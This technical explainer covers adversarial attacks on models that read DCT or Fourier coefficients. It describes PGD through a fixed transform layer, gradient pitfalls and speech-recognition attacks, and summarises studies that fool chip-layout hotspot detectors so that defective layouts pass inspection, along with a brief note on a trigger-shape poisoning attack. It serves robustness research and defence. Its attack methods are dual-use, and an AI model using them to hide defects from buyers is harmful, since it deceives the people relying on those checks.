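A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. A DCT coefficient is also a weighted sum of a block's pixels, so a convolutional layer can compute it exactly. The layer needs one filter per coefficient, each the size of the block. Its stride, the distance between filter positions, must equal the block width so that the blocks don't overlap. It must also have no bias, the constant that a layer normally adds to the sum. For an 8×8 block, the filter for coefficient $(u,v)$ holds the 64 numbers that multiply the pixels in the DCT formula. Each number is the product of two cosines and the weights $w_u$ and $w_v$.

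A full 8×8 DCT takes 64 such filters. Given a 224×224 brightness channel, the layer produces a 28×28×64 array, with one position per block and one channel per coefficient. The programmer truncates the transform by leaving out filters. Liu and colleagues use 32 filters, each 100×100 with a stride of 100, to turn a 2000×2000 chip layout into a 20×20×32 array.

In the backward pass, the layer multiplies each filter by the gradient of its coefficient and adds the scaled filters to get the gradient for the block's pixels. Each pixel receives contributions only from the coefficients of its own block.

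Mathematical convolution flips the filter before applying it, but the convolutional layers in the main deep-learning libraries don't. If a library does flip the filter, every coefficient with $u+v$ odd has the wrong sign, because flipping rotates the coefficient's pattern by half a turn, which reverses the pattern's sign.

Another mistake is to run the DCT with gradient recording turned off, which stops the gradient at the coefficients. The filter weights must stay frozen, but the gradient must still pass through the layer to the image. *Autograd mechanics*, a page in the documentation of the deep-learning library PyTorch, explains that the library records an operation for the backward pass if at least one input requires a gradient. Freezing the filters is therefore harmless as long as the image requires a gradient. PyTorch's no-grad and inference modes, however, record nothing. The page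 lists data processing as a typical use of inference mode, so a programmer who thinks of the DCT as data processing might run it in that mode.

### An attack step with the rules enforced on pixels

Once the layer is in place, PGD needs no special treatment of frequencies. For an ℓ∞ limit and pixels between 0 and 1, the attack is:

```
# x0: original image        y: correct label
# T:  fixed transform layer f: model that reads coefficients
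lower = max(0, x0 - eps)
upper = min(1, x0 + eps)
x = x0                      # or a random image between the bounds

repeat for each step:
    z    = T(x)
    loss = L(f(z), y)
    g    = gradient of loss with respect to x, not z
    x    = x + alpha * sign(g)
    x    = clip(x, lower, upper)

return x
```

The attack recomputes the coefficients `z` from the current image at each step instead of editing them. The two bounds combine the pixel range with the perturbation limit. Where the constraints are stricter, as with binary images or chip layouts, the attacker can use the same pixel gradient to choose among the allowed changes.

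Suppose the original pixels are (0.95, 0.75), and both `eps` and `alpha` are 0.1. The full gradient (−0.071, 0.495) moves the pixels to (0.85, 0.85), which is valid. The truncated gradient (0.212, 0.212) moves them to (1.05, 0.85), and clipping brings them back to (1, 0.85). The layer then computes $c_1=1.308$ from the clipped pixels, so the next gradient is computed at an input the attacker could deliver.

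### Two arrangements that are easy to confuse

The literature also contains attacks that put a fixed DCT in front of a network for a different purpose. The two arrangements are

$$\text{pixels}\to T\to\text{frequency model},\qquad \text{coefficients}\to T^{-1}\to\text{pixel model}.$$

In the arrangement on the left, the model reads coefficients and the attacker searches over pixels, so the gradient passes from coefficients to pixels through $T^{\mathsf T}$. In the arrangement on the right, the model is an ordinary pixel network and the attacker searches over coefficients, usually to shape the perturbation by frequency. The gradient then passes from pixels to coefficients through the transpose of $T^{-1}$, which is $T$ itself if the transform is orthonormal. *Perception Improvement for Free* uses this second arrangement, applying the chain rule to an estimated pixel gradient to find the gradient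 for each DCT coefficient.

The arrangement on the right often begins with a DCT too, so the two are easy to confuse. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) and *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (Awasthi, Yu and colleagues, 2020) both place a DCT and then an inverse DCT before a pixel network, and add the perturbation between the two. Awasthi and colleagues then clip the pixels to the valid range. The network still reads pixels, so a successful attack of this kind is not evidence about models that read coefficients.

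### Magnitude, logarithm and phase

Some models apply a nonlinear function to the coefficients before reading them. *SpectralDefense* (2021), for example, tests detectors of adversarial images that read only the magnitudes or only the phases of the Fourier coefficients. The attacker first has to differentiate the nonlinear function, and the transpose rule then carries the gradient from the coefficients to the pixels as before. Some of these functions have derivatives that are undefined at zero or very large near it.

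Write one complex coefficient as $a+ib$, with magnitude $r=\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ and phase $\theta$. The derivatives with respect to its real and imaginary parts are:

| Quantity | Derivative in $a$ | Derivative in $b$ | Length of gradient | As $r$ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r^2$ | $2a$ | $2b$ | $2r$ | goes to 0 |
| $r$ | $a/r$ | $b/r$ | 1 | length stays 1, direction undefined at 0 |
| $\log r$ | $a/r^2$ | $b/r^2$ | $1/r$ | grows without limit |
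| $\theta$ | $-b/r^2$ | $a/r^2$ | $1/r$ | grows without limit |

After the inverse transform, each of these gradients is a wave in the image. The magnitude gradient lines up with the wave already present, so adding it strengthens that wave. The phase gradient is a quarter of a cycle out of step, so adding it shifts the crests sideways. A faint wave shifts more easily than a strong one, which is why the phase gradient contains $1/r$. *STFT spectral loss for training a neural speech waveform model* (2018) derives the magnitude case for sound and notes that an inverse fast Fourier transform sums the contributions of all frequencies efficiently.

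The logarithm has a slope of 1,000 at $r=0.001$, compared with 1 at $r=1$. A gradient that steep is accurate only over very small changes. Suppose a model reads $\log|c_2|$ from the pixels (0.5005, 0.4995), so that $c_2=0.0007$ and the slope is about 1,400. An attacker who wants to lower $\log|c_2|$ follows the gradient and moves each pixel by 0.01. The gradient predicts a fall of 20, but the step takes $c_2$ past zero to −0.0134, so $\log|c_2|$ rises by 2.9. In a full image, the steep gradients of a few nearly absent frequencies can also outweigh those of frequencies that matter more. Either effect can cause gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack.

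Designers usually add a small constant $\eta$ inside the logarithm, so the slope of $\log(r+\eta)$ is $1/(r+\eta)$, which can't exceed $1/\eta$. But *SAME* (2026), a paper on compressing music with a neural network, warns that a constant such as $10^{-8}$ still produces very large gradients at weak frequencies. The common remedy, a constant of 1, suppresses these gradients, but the curve then changes from roughly linear to logarithmic at the same magnitude however loud the signal is. *SAME* instead divides the magnitudes by a measure of their spread before adding 1.

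Squaring the magnitude before taking the logarithm makes the function smoother. *SING* (2018), which trains a network to generate musical notes, uses $\log(\eta+r^2)$. Its slope, $2r/(\eta+r^2)$, is zero at $r=0$ and peaks at $1/\sqrt\eta$ when $r=\sqrt\eta$. The slope can reach 1,000 when $\eta=10^{-6}$, but at most 1 when $\eta=1$, the value that gave *SING* its best sound.

*SAME* and *SING* set these constants for training losses. An attacker has less freedom and must keep the deployed model's constant in the forward pass, because changing it would mean attacking a different model. The attacker can still use a larger constant in the backward pass or take smaller steps.

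At $r=0$, the gradient depends on how the code computes the magnitude. Zeros are common in practice. In a perfectly flat image, for example, every frequency coefficient except the average is zero. PyTorch gives the square root an infinite slope at zero, so if the code computes $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ step by step, the backward pass multiplies infinity by $2a=0$ and gets NaN (not a number). The inverse Fourier transform then spreads the NaN to every pixel. If the code calls a built-in absolute-value function instead, PyTorch's documented rule for convex functions gives a gradient of zero. Adding $\eta$ under the square root also avoids the NaN.

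A tiny change in a coefficient can also make its phase jump from just below π to just above −π, although the two angles are nearly the same. The loss in *STFT spectral loss for training a neural speech waveform model* avoids this by comparing points on a circle instead of raw angles. A model could avoid the jump too by reading the cosine and sine of the phase. The phase of a coefficient near zero is still unstable with either method. *A Non-iterative Method for (Re)Construction of Phase from STFT Magnitude* (2016), which recovers the phases of a sound from its magnitudes, gives the weakest coefficients random phases because its phase estimates for them are unreliable.

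### How automatic differentiation handles complex numbers

The DFT produces complex numbers, and most functions in a network have no derivative in the strict complex sense. Even taking the complex conjugate fails the test, as Krämer points out. Software gets around this by treating each complex number as a pair of real numbers and differentiating with respect to both. If $F$ is the DFT matrix, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to the real and imaginary parts of the coefficients, then

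$$\nabla_xL=\mathrm{Re}\big[F^*(g_a+ig_b)\big],$$

where the star means the conjugate transpose. Taking the real part is exact here, because the pixels are real and can't change in an imaginary direction. This differs from taking the real part of an image after editing its coefficients, which can halve the intended change.

Libraries often store only half the Fourier coefficients of a real image, since conjugate symmetry determines the rest. The inverse routine for that format fills in the missing coefficients, so a hand-written gradient that uses it counts most coefficients twice.

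Libraries also use different conventions for complex gradients. Krämer differentiated $z^2/2$ at $z=1+i$ in three of them. PyTorch and TensorFlow returned $1-i$, and JAX returned $1+i$. According to the PyTorch documentation, the choice makes no difference when a function has real inputs and outputs, even if its intermediate values are complex. In an attack, the map from pixels through a DFT to the loss is such a function, so all three libraries should give the same pixel gradient.

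PyTorch and JAX use different conventions for complex gradients, which matters to someone who takes the gradient at the complex coefficients and steps along it. Suppose the loss is the imaginary part of one coefficient. Adding a positive multiple of $i$ to that coefficient raises the loss. PyTorch returns $i$ as the gradient, but JAX returns $-i$, so a JAX user who adds the reported gradient lowers the loss. Taking the conjugate of JAX's gradient first fixes the problem.

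### The precedent in speech recognition

Researchers attacking speech recognisers met the same problem, because those systems usually turn sound into frequency features before passing it to a network. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) reports that an early general-purpose attack could not pass gradients through this step, so it produced adversarial spectrograms but no adversarial sound. *Did you hear that?* (2018) describes the feature layers as not differentiable and uses a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients.

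DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, uses audio features that are differentiable except at isolated points. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore computed the gradient from the loss through the network and the feature extraction to the raw audio samples, which they kept within the 16-bit range. They made DeepSpeech transcribe chosen phrases in every case they tried. A single gradient step was not enough, which they attributed partly to the nonlinearity of the features.

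*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) builds feature extraction into the network of another recogniser, Kaldi, as four fixed layers: a window that selects a short stretch of sound, a DFT, a squared magnitude and a logarithm. The attack also scales the gradient at each frequency according to how much change a listener would notice there, so it can favour certain frequencies while still changing only the audio samples.

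The success of such an attack can depend on an accurate derivative. *WaveGuard* (2021) tests defences that transform audio before recognition against several attacks, including some that treat the transformation as the identity in the backward pass. This shortcut worked against rounding and filtering but failed against defences that extract mel-frequency or linear-prediction features and rebuild the sound from them.

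### Checking the layer

An error in the layer can make an attack fail, and the researcher may mistake the failure for robustness. The most basic check is to run the same images through the layer and through the production code, and confirm that each pair of coefficients agrees to within floating-point error. The predictions should then agree too. Schönherr and colleagues note that their combined network keeps the original recogniser's accuracy. For a DCT followed by its inverse, Awasthi and colleagues point out that the output must equal the original network's when the coefficients are unperturbed.

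Simple test blocks help locate a disagreement. An 8×8 block of ones should give a DC coefficient of 8 and zeros elsewhere. If the layer skips JPEG's subtraction of 128, the DC coefficient is too large by 1,024 and the others are correct. A block that differs from its mirror images and its transpose will reveal flipped filters and swapped rows and columns, which a symmetrical block can hide. The programmer should also check the order of the coefficients, since JPEG stores them in a zigzag and a convolutional layer may list them row by row.

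For a transform meant to be orthonormal, $T^{\mathsf T}T$ should equal the identity matrix. Checking this catches errors that look harmless in code. In the 8×8 case, for instance, swapping the pixel and frequency indices inside the cosine gives every row after the first a squared length of 1.125 instead of 1.

Correct coefficients don't guarantee a correct gradient. The attacker can test the backward pass of a linear layer with two random arrays, $v$ for pixels and $g$ for coefficients, because the transpose must satisfy

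$$g\cdot(Tv)=(T^{\mathsf T}g)\cdot v.$$

In the two-pixel case with $g=(0.3,-0.4)$ and $v=(1,2)$, both sides of the identity equal 0.919. Krämer uses the general form of this identity to define the backward pass. Krämer doesn't recommend a tolerance for the comparison, but the two sides should differ only by rounding error.

Finite differences test the whole chain, including magnitudes, logarithms and the network itself. The attacker picks a random direction $v$ in pixels and a small step $h$, and checks that

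$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}\approx\nabla_xL\cdot v.$$

Checking the gradient against a finite difference needs double precision, since single precision keeps only about seven digits and most of them cancel in the subtraction. The two values can also differ even when the code is correct, if the step crosses a kink in the network or passes near a point where a coefficient's magnitude is zero, so it helps to try several directions and step sizes. A gradient of exactly zero usually means the code has disconnected the image from the loss.

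The chain must also start from the pixels the attacker will submit. If a system shrinks a colour photograph, converts it to brightness and colour channels, and then applies the DCT, the chain must include all of these steps. Colour conversion and resizing by interpolation are linear apart from constant offsets, so the transpose rule applies to them too. For example, brightness is $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$, so a brightness gradient of 1 becomes (0.299, 0.587, 0.114) for red, green and blue. If the encoder averages each 2×2 group of colour values, each of the four original values gets a quarter of the group's gradient.

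If the gradient stops partway, the attacker's limits apply to intermediate values instead of pixels. A brightness of 255 and a blue-difference value of 255 are each in range, but converting the pair back gives a blue value of about 480, above the maximum of 255. Resizing causes a similar problem, because a perturbation that the attacker computes at the small size and then enlarges will generally change when the system shrinks the image again. Resizing routines also smooth images differently, so the layer should copy the production routine exactly.

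After the attack, the attacker should save the image in the format the system accepts and send it through the unmodified system. This tests the file itself, including any rounding that the differentiable chain left out.

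## How did a transform layer make the attack work on chip layouts?

Chip layouts were an early and hard test of this approach, because a layout has to obey much stricter rules than a limit on pixel values. In 2019, Liu and colleagues attacked two networks that use a layout's DCT coefficients to predict whether it will print badly. According to them, nobody had studied adversarial attacks on chip-design software before.

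### Printing defects and the networks that predict them

Manufacturers print a chip's patterns onto silicon with light whose wavelength is much longer than the patterns are wide. Neighbouring shapes affect each other's printing, and some arrangements, called hotspots, fail when factory conditions vary slightly. Simulating the optics finds hotspots accurately but takes too long for a whole chip, so researchers have trained convolutional networks to predict them from the chip's layout.

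The layouts in the study contain vias, which are square connections between metal layers, and assist features, which are narrow rectangles, too small to print, that engineers add to help nearby vias print correctly. Liu and colleagues imagine a dishonest vendor who sells a ready-made block of circuitry that contains hotspots. The vendor has added a few extra assist features so that the buyer finds nothing wrong when running a detector over the block as a quick check.

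The standard public benchmark came without its design rules or simulation settings, so Liu and colleagues generated 10,403 layouts of their own. Each is a binary image covering 2,000×2,000 nanometres at one pixel per nanometre. They labelled the layouts using a commercial simulator. A layout counts as a hotspot if the printed edge of any via, measured at the middle of each side, is more than 2 nanometres out of place.

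The first detector, Network A, has nine layers and keeps the 32 lowest-frequency coefficients of each 100×100-pixel block, which reduces four million pixels to 12,800 numbers. The second, Network B, has 15 layers and keeps 36 coefficients per block. Each network correctly classified about 72% of the hotspots and about 72% of the clean layouts in the test set.

### Why the attack starts from the drawing

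Besides the missing coefficients, Liu and colleagues give two other reasons for not altering the coefficients and inverting the transform. The rebuilt layout might not obey the design rules, and it is hard to find a coefficient change that takes pixels exactly from 0 to 1.

The DC coefficient shows why this last requirement is hard to meet. Because these detectors use an unweighted DCT, a block's DC coefficient is the number of pixels equal to 1. A gradient step might raise it by 812.6, but a count can only change by whole numbers. Adding a 40×40 rectangle inside the block raises it by 1,600 and changes many other coefficients by amounts that depend on where the rectangle is.

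They therefore put the DCT at the front of each detector as a convolutional layer, which gave them a gradient for every pixel of the drawing, where the rules are easy to state. The attacker may add assist features but may not move vias, since that could change what the circuit does. Each new feature must be a rectangle 40 nanometres wide and 40 to 90 nanometres long. It must be at least 40 nanometres from any other assist feature and at least 100 nanometres from any via. In the experiments, the rectangles came in six lengths and shared one orientation.

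### From pixel gradients to legal rectangles

If $p$ is the detector's probability that the layout is a hotspot, the attacker's loss is $2p^2$, so lowering the loss means lowering $p$. The attack adds one rectangle at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
2. Try each of the six rectangles at each position on a 40-nanometre grid. If it would break a rule, give it a score of infinity. Otherwise, its score is the sum of the gradients of the pixels it would cover.
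3. Take the 180 rectangles with the lowest scores, insert each into its own copy of the layout, and run the detector on every copy.
4. Keep the rectangle that gives the lowest loss.
5. Stop if $p$ is now 0.5 or less. Otherwise, repeat from the new layout, up to a total of 20 rectangles.

The grid leaves out a 200-nanometre border, so it has roughly 40×40 positions, which give about 9,600 combinations of position and length. On average, the 180 candidates were about 11% of the possible insertions, which implies only around 1,600 combinations were legal in a typical layout.

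This attack chooses only among legal insertions, so unlike PGD, it never leaves the permitted set. That suits design rules, since there may be no simple way to turn an illegal layout into the nearest legal one.

### Why the gradient is only a guide

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but an inserted rectangle takes between 1,600 and 3,600 pixels all the way from 0 to 1. Let $r$ be an image that is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere, and let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the coefficients. The rectangle's score is

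$$\sum_{i\in r}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=(T^{\mathsf T}g)\cdot r=g\cdot(Tr).$$

The DCT is linear, so $Tr$ is exactly how much the rectangle changes the coefficients, however large the change. The error therefore comes only from the network behind the transform layer, where $g$ may change considerably between the old coefficients and the new ones.

Suppose the loss depends on a single coefficient as $L=(z-1)^2$, and $z$ is currently 0. The loss is 1 and its slope is −2. A long rectangle that raises $z$ by 3 gets a score of −6, and a short one that raises $z$ by 1 gets −2, so the long rectangle ranks first by gradient. But adding it would raise the loss to 4, while adding the short one would reduce it to 0. The 180 trials are meant to catch such mistakes by running the detector on the candidate rectangles. An attacker with a photograph could take a small step and recompute the gradient,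 but an attacker with a layout has to add a whole rectangle at a time.

### How often the attack worked

Liu and colleagues compared this white-box attack with an exhaustive one. For every legal rectangle, the exhaustive attack computes the DCT of the altered layout and queries the detector. It then keeps the best rectangle and repeats. It needs only the detector's output probability, so it doesn't use gradients or a transform layer. Both attacks started from hotspots that the detector had correctly recognised.

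| | White-box, A | White-box, B | Exhaustive, A | Exhaustive, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layouts attacked | 500 | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| Detector fooled | 99.7% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| Mean running time (seconds) | 8.6 | 45.1 | 350.5 | 677.3 |
| Average rectangles added | 5.3 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Average area changed | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Some of these percentages don't match a whole number of layouts, but the discrepancies are too small to matter. For example, the white-box attack fooled Network A on 498 of 500 layouts, which is 99.6%.

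Both attacks produce legal layouts because they choose among legal rectangles. The transform layer made the white-box attack about 41 times faster than the exhaustive one on Network A and 15 times faster on Network B. On Network B, the white-box attack missed some successes that the exhaustive attack found, probably because the best rectangle was sometimes not among its 180 candidates. The exhaustive attack isn't guaranteed to find the smallest edit either, since choosing the best single rectangle at each step may not lead to the best combination.

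About 13% of the successful white-box attacks on Network A and 10% of those on Network B needed only one rectangle to hide the hotspot. Half needed four or fewer rectangles on Network A and seven or fewer on Network B.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested whether the detectors are vulnerable because they discard over 99% of the coefficients. In *Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on ML-based CAD*, the journal version of the study, they trained a copy of Network A that reads 160 coefficients per block, five times as many as the original. The attack succeeded every time and needed only 2.9 rectangles on average, so keeping more coefficients did not help. The experiment doesn't include a detector that reads pixels directly.

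The journal version also tested the layouts that fooled Network A on other detectors. They fooled a 13-layer network 10.5% of the time and never fooled Network B. Network B misses 28% of ordinary hotspots, so the zero presumably excludes layouts it already got wrong. The vendor would need access to the buyer's detector, or a much better substitute than Network A was for Network B.

### Is the altered layout still defective?

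An adversarial example has to keep its true label. Researchers usually assume that a slightly altered photograph does, since small pixel changes don't turn a horse into a bird. This assumption is much less safe for hotspots, because the label depends on whether an edge prints more than 2 nanometres out of place, and assist features exist to correct that kind of error. If an added rectangle repairs the defect, the detector's classification of the layout as clean is correct. Shuyuan Sun, whose method generates adversarial layouts near the boundary between hotspots and clean layouts, also takes the labels from simulation and reports that the results are very sensitive to the distance between shapes.

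Liu and colleagues therefore put the successful layouts back through the simulator.

| | White-box, A | White-box, B | Exhaustive, A | Exhaustive, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled the detector | 99.7% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| Still a hotspot, among those | 84.4% | 77.4% | 86.7% | 77.9% |
| Both | about 84% | about 66% | about 86% | about 73% |

The last row, from the journal version, gives the proper success rate. Between 13% and 23% of the apparent successes had actually repaired the defect in the layout. Checking the design rules could not have revealed this, because a repaired layout and a defective one can both be legal. For an attack to be valid, the label the attacker wants to hide must also still be true, and simulation checks this.

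A detector that is right only 72% of the time may be unusually easy to fool, so Liu and colleagues also attacked one they had trained on the public benchmark. It recognised 92.7% of hotspots and 98.5% of clean layouts. The exhaustive attack fooled it on 127 of 164 hotspots, or 77.4%. High accuracy didn't prevent the attack, but this result is weaker than the others. The attack added larger shapes that do print, covering 2.1% of the area on average, and followed design rules that the researchers had inferred from the data. Without the simulation settings, they could not check whether the altered layouts were still hotspots. They argue that such small changes probably didn't repair the hotspots, but in their own simulations, changes of only 0.3% to 0.5% had repaired some.

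### Retraining on altered layouts

The same attack can supply training data for a defence. Liu and colleagues attacked the 2,070 training hotspots that Network A recognised and obtained 1,725 altered layouts that fooled it and were still hotspots in simulation. They added these to the training set, labelled as hotspots, and retrained the network. A second round against the retrained network added another 2,141, after which the training set held more altered hotspots than original ones.

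The white-box attack's success rate on held-out hotspots fell from 99.7% to 73.6% after the first round and 37.2% after the second. The network still recognised 72% of ordinary hotspots. Successful attacks added about seven rectangles, up from five. Simulation matters here too, because a repaired layout labelled as a hotspot would be an incorrect training example.

These percentages count cases where the detector was fooled, without the simulation check, and they come from the same attack that produced the training data. Liu and colleagues expect retraining to give some protection against other attacks but can't guarantee it, since another method may find different edits. They report no exhaustive search against the retrained networks. That search had found successful edits on Network B that the white-box attack missed, so 37.2% is better read as a minimum.

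### Searching over combinations of edits

Adding the best rectangle one at a time can miss edits that work well together, and the 2019 attack can't remove an assist feature. *Attacking a CNN-based Layout Hotspot Detector Using Group Gradient Method* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), by a group that includes several of the original researchers, addressed both problems.

They first prepare about 100 candidate edits $X_i$, each of which adds a legal rectangle or removes an existing assist feature. The new rectangles don't conflict with one another or with the original shapes. Each edit gets a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and the attack minimises

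$$\|\alpha\|_2^2+\lambda f\Big(X+\sum_i\alpha_iX_i\Big),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_i}},$$

where $X$ is the original layout and $f$ is positive when the detector predicts a hotspot. The first term favours small edits and the second favours fooling the detector. The search runs over $\beta$, which can take any value. During the search, the layout contains partly inserted rectangles, which no real layout could have. Once such a mixture fools the detector, the attack applies whole edits in order of weight until a proper binary layout fools it too.

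The weights $\alpha_i$ start near zero because every $\beta_i$ starts at −10. The curve that turns $\beta_i$ into $\alpha_i$ is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.000045, so the gradient would barely move the weights. The tanh substitution has the same problem near the ends of its interval. Yang and colleagues compensate by starting $\lambda$ at 100,000.

They compared the two attacks on a detector that recognised 83.94% of hotspots. With one edit allowed, recognition fell to 61.81% under the new method and 73.44% under the 2019 method. With three edits, it fell to 45.75% and 56.06%. The new method took longer when only one edit was allowed, 11.35 seconds per layout against 7.83, but its running time grew less as the limit rose. Some of its advantage may come from being able to remove features rather than from its better search, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. Yang and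 colleagues require altered layouts to remain hotspots but don't report how many did so in simulation.

### A defence built from the design rules

In 2022, Pan, Chang and colleagues, in *Robustify ML-Based Lithography Hotspot Detectors*, used the design rules for defence. They started from curvature regularisation, which penalises a network during training if its gradient changes much when the input moves a short way. The penalty is

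$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, $z$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ is the distance moved. The usual method takes $z$ from the sign of the gradient, which suits an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. Pan and colleagues replaced it with a direction that raises every pixel where a new assist feature could legally go and lowers every pixel of the existing ones.

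They tested four versions of a detector with a DCT layer against the attack of Yang and colleagues, allowing up to 20 edits.

| Training method | Hotspots recognised before the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3% | 40.8% |
| Adversarial training | 69.0% | 44.0% |
| Curvature regularisation | 82.0% | 23.1% |
| Rule-guided regularisation | 85.0% | 18.8% |

The rule-guided version did best on both measures. Pan and colleagues used adversarial training more lightly than the 2019 study, with 750 altered layouts and a single round, which may explain why it failed for them despite the 2019 result. Their described procedure also has no simulation step, so layouts that the alterations had repaired could have entered the training set labelled as hotspots. Their figures for adversarial training don't quite agree. A 44.0% attack success rate implies that the detector still recognises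 about 39% of hotspots after the attack, but they list 59.5%, which would make adversarial training look better than the rule-guided method. Their discussion supports the 44.0%.

The attack also may not have tested these detectors thoroughly. It fooled even the undefended one only 40.8% of the time, far below the 2019 rates, although the data and the network's training differ. The penalty is based on a much smaller change than the attacker makes. With $h=1$, it spreads a change of length 1 over the whole permitted region, whereas inserting one 40×40 rectangle is a change of length 40. An exhaustive search would be a useful further test because it doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't affect its result.

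### Other attacks and newer detectors

Some of the same researchers also studied an attacker who tampers with the training data. In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, Liu, Tan and colleagues describe an attack that teaches the detector to overlook hotspots whenever a particular trigger shape is present. *Bias Busters* (2020), which proposes a defence, notes that the attacker needs to alter less than 4% of the training layouts. The altered layouts are all labelled correctly, so simulating them again doesn't reveal the tampering, although simulation can expose a hidden hotspot in a finished layout.

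Holtz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, also used small but valid layout edits, this time to test networks that predict where a chip's wiring will be too crowded. The edits left the global routing of the wires the same, so the correct prediction should not have changed, but the networks predicted large changes in congestion. Training for robustness reduced the problem. As with hotspots, the test requires a separate calculation of the right answer.

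Hotspot detectors have improved considerably since these attacks. *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a detector that finds 99.78% of hotspots and raises false alarms on 5.29% of clean layouts, though on different data from the 2019 study. The detector learns to mark the defect's location before classifying the layout. Sun, Jiang and colleagues also examined earlier detectors with a method that highlights the most influential parts of an input, and the highlighted areas were often far from the real defect. This is consistent with what Liu and colleagues suspected, that their networks had not fully learned the physics of printing. A detector that relies on the area around the defect might be harder to fool, but its accuracy on ordinary layouts doesn't show whether it is.

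The design rules in the 2019 study suit older manufacturing processes, the 32 to 45 nanometre generations. More complex rules leave the attacker fewer legal edits, which could make the search faster but less likely to succeed. *Node2Node* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing detectors rely on labelled data from a particular process and generalise poorly to others, so the detectors would have to change too.

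## Should the perturbation limit be set in pixels or in coefficients?

The attacks on chip layouts needed no perturbation limit ε, because the design rules confined the attacker to a few small rectangles. With photographs, the researcher has to choose a limit. If the model reads coefficients, that limit can apply to either the pixels or the coefficients, and the same ε can allow very different changes in the two spaces.

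### What a rotation does to the two norms

An orthonormal transform is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It preserves length, so an ℓ2 limit of ε on the coefficients permits exactly the same images as an ℓ2 limit of ε on the pixels. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) searches over DCT coefficients with an ℓ2 limit of 3, which is equivalent to an ℓ2 limit of 3 on the pixels if the DCT is orthonormal.

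A change is guaranteed to have the same L2 length in pixels and in coefficients only if the transform is full and orthonormal. A truncated orthonormal transform can shorten a change but never lengthen it, so a small change in the coefficients a model reads may come with a large change in the ones it ignores. An overcomplete transform can stretch some changes more than others. For example, if two pixels $a$ and $b$ are turned into the three coefficients $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the pixel change (0.1, −0.1) keeps its length, while (0.1, 0.1) becomes √3 times as long.

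Even when the transform is only a rotation, an ℓ∞ limit on the coefficients permits different changes from the same limit on the pixels. The permitted changes form a cube, or a square for two pixels, and the transform rotates it. In the two-pixel DCT, a coefficient limit of 0.1 lets the attacker change the coefficients by (0.1, 0.1), which changes the pixels by (0.141, 0) and so exceeds a pixel limit of 0.1. A pixel limit of 0.1 lets the attacker change both pixels by 0.1, which changes the coefficients by (0.141, 0) and so exceeds the coefficient limit.

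The two cubes have the same volume, but with many pixels they overlap very little. For a random change from the coefficient cube of an 8×8 block, each pixel's change roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.58ε, so about 8% of pixels change by more than ε. The chance that all 64 pixels stay within ε is roughly 0.4%.

### The conversion factors

To find the most a coefficient limit can do to one pixel, write the change to pixel $i$ as $\delta_i=\sum_kT_{k,i}w_k$. If every $|w_k|$ is at most ε, the largest possible value is

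$$\max|\delta_i|=\varepsilon\sum_k|T_{k,i}|,$$

which the attacker reaches by giving each $w_k$ the sign of $T_{k,i}$. In an 8×8 DCT, $T$ is built from products of two entries of $C$, so the sum splits into a factor for the pixel's row and a factor for its column. Each factor is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac18}+\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{7}\cos\frac{k\pi}{16}=0.354+2.288=2.642.$$

The product is 6.98 for every pixel, because moving to another pixel only reorders the absolute values of the cosines. An attacker who may change each coefficient by ε can therefore change any chosen pixel by 6.98ε, which puts about three quarters of the perturbation's energy into that pixel.

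Conversely, suppose the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε and wants to move one coefficient as far as possible. The attacker should change every pixel by ε, matching the sign of the coefficient's pattern at that pixel. The coefficient then moves by ε times the sum of the pattern's absolute values. For the DC coefficient, whose pattern is 1/8 everywhere, this gives 64ε/8 = 8ε. Three other coefficients can also move by 8ε, and the maximum for each of the rest is at least 6.57ε.

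| Orthonormal DCT | Largest pixel change under a coefficient limit of ε | Largest coefficient change under a pixel limit of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 1.41ε | 1.41ε |
| 8×8 block | 6.98ε | 8ε |
| 32×32 image | 26.5ε | 32ε |
| 224×224 image | 182ε | 224ε |

The factors grow with the size of the transform, so a coefficient limit is hard to interpret without the block size. A limit of 0.01 on an 8×8 DCT allows a pixel to change by at most 0.07. The same limit on a DCT of a whole 224×224 image allows any single pixel to go from black to white.

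Scaling matters just as much. If the code omits the weights that make the 8×8 DCT orthonormal, a coefficient limit of ε allows a pixel to change by only up to 1.61ε, while a pixel limit of ε allows the DC coefficient to change by up to 64ε.

### A coefficient limit of 0.003 and a pixel change of 0.122

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of several image classifiers with an 8×8 DCT and attacked the resulting models under a pixel limit and, separately, under a coefficient limit. They report that with a coefficient limit of 0.003, pixels changed by as much as 0.122. This figure, which they don't explain, shows how much depends on these conventions.

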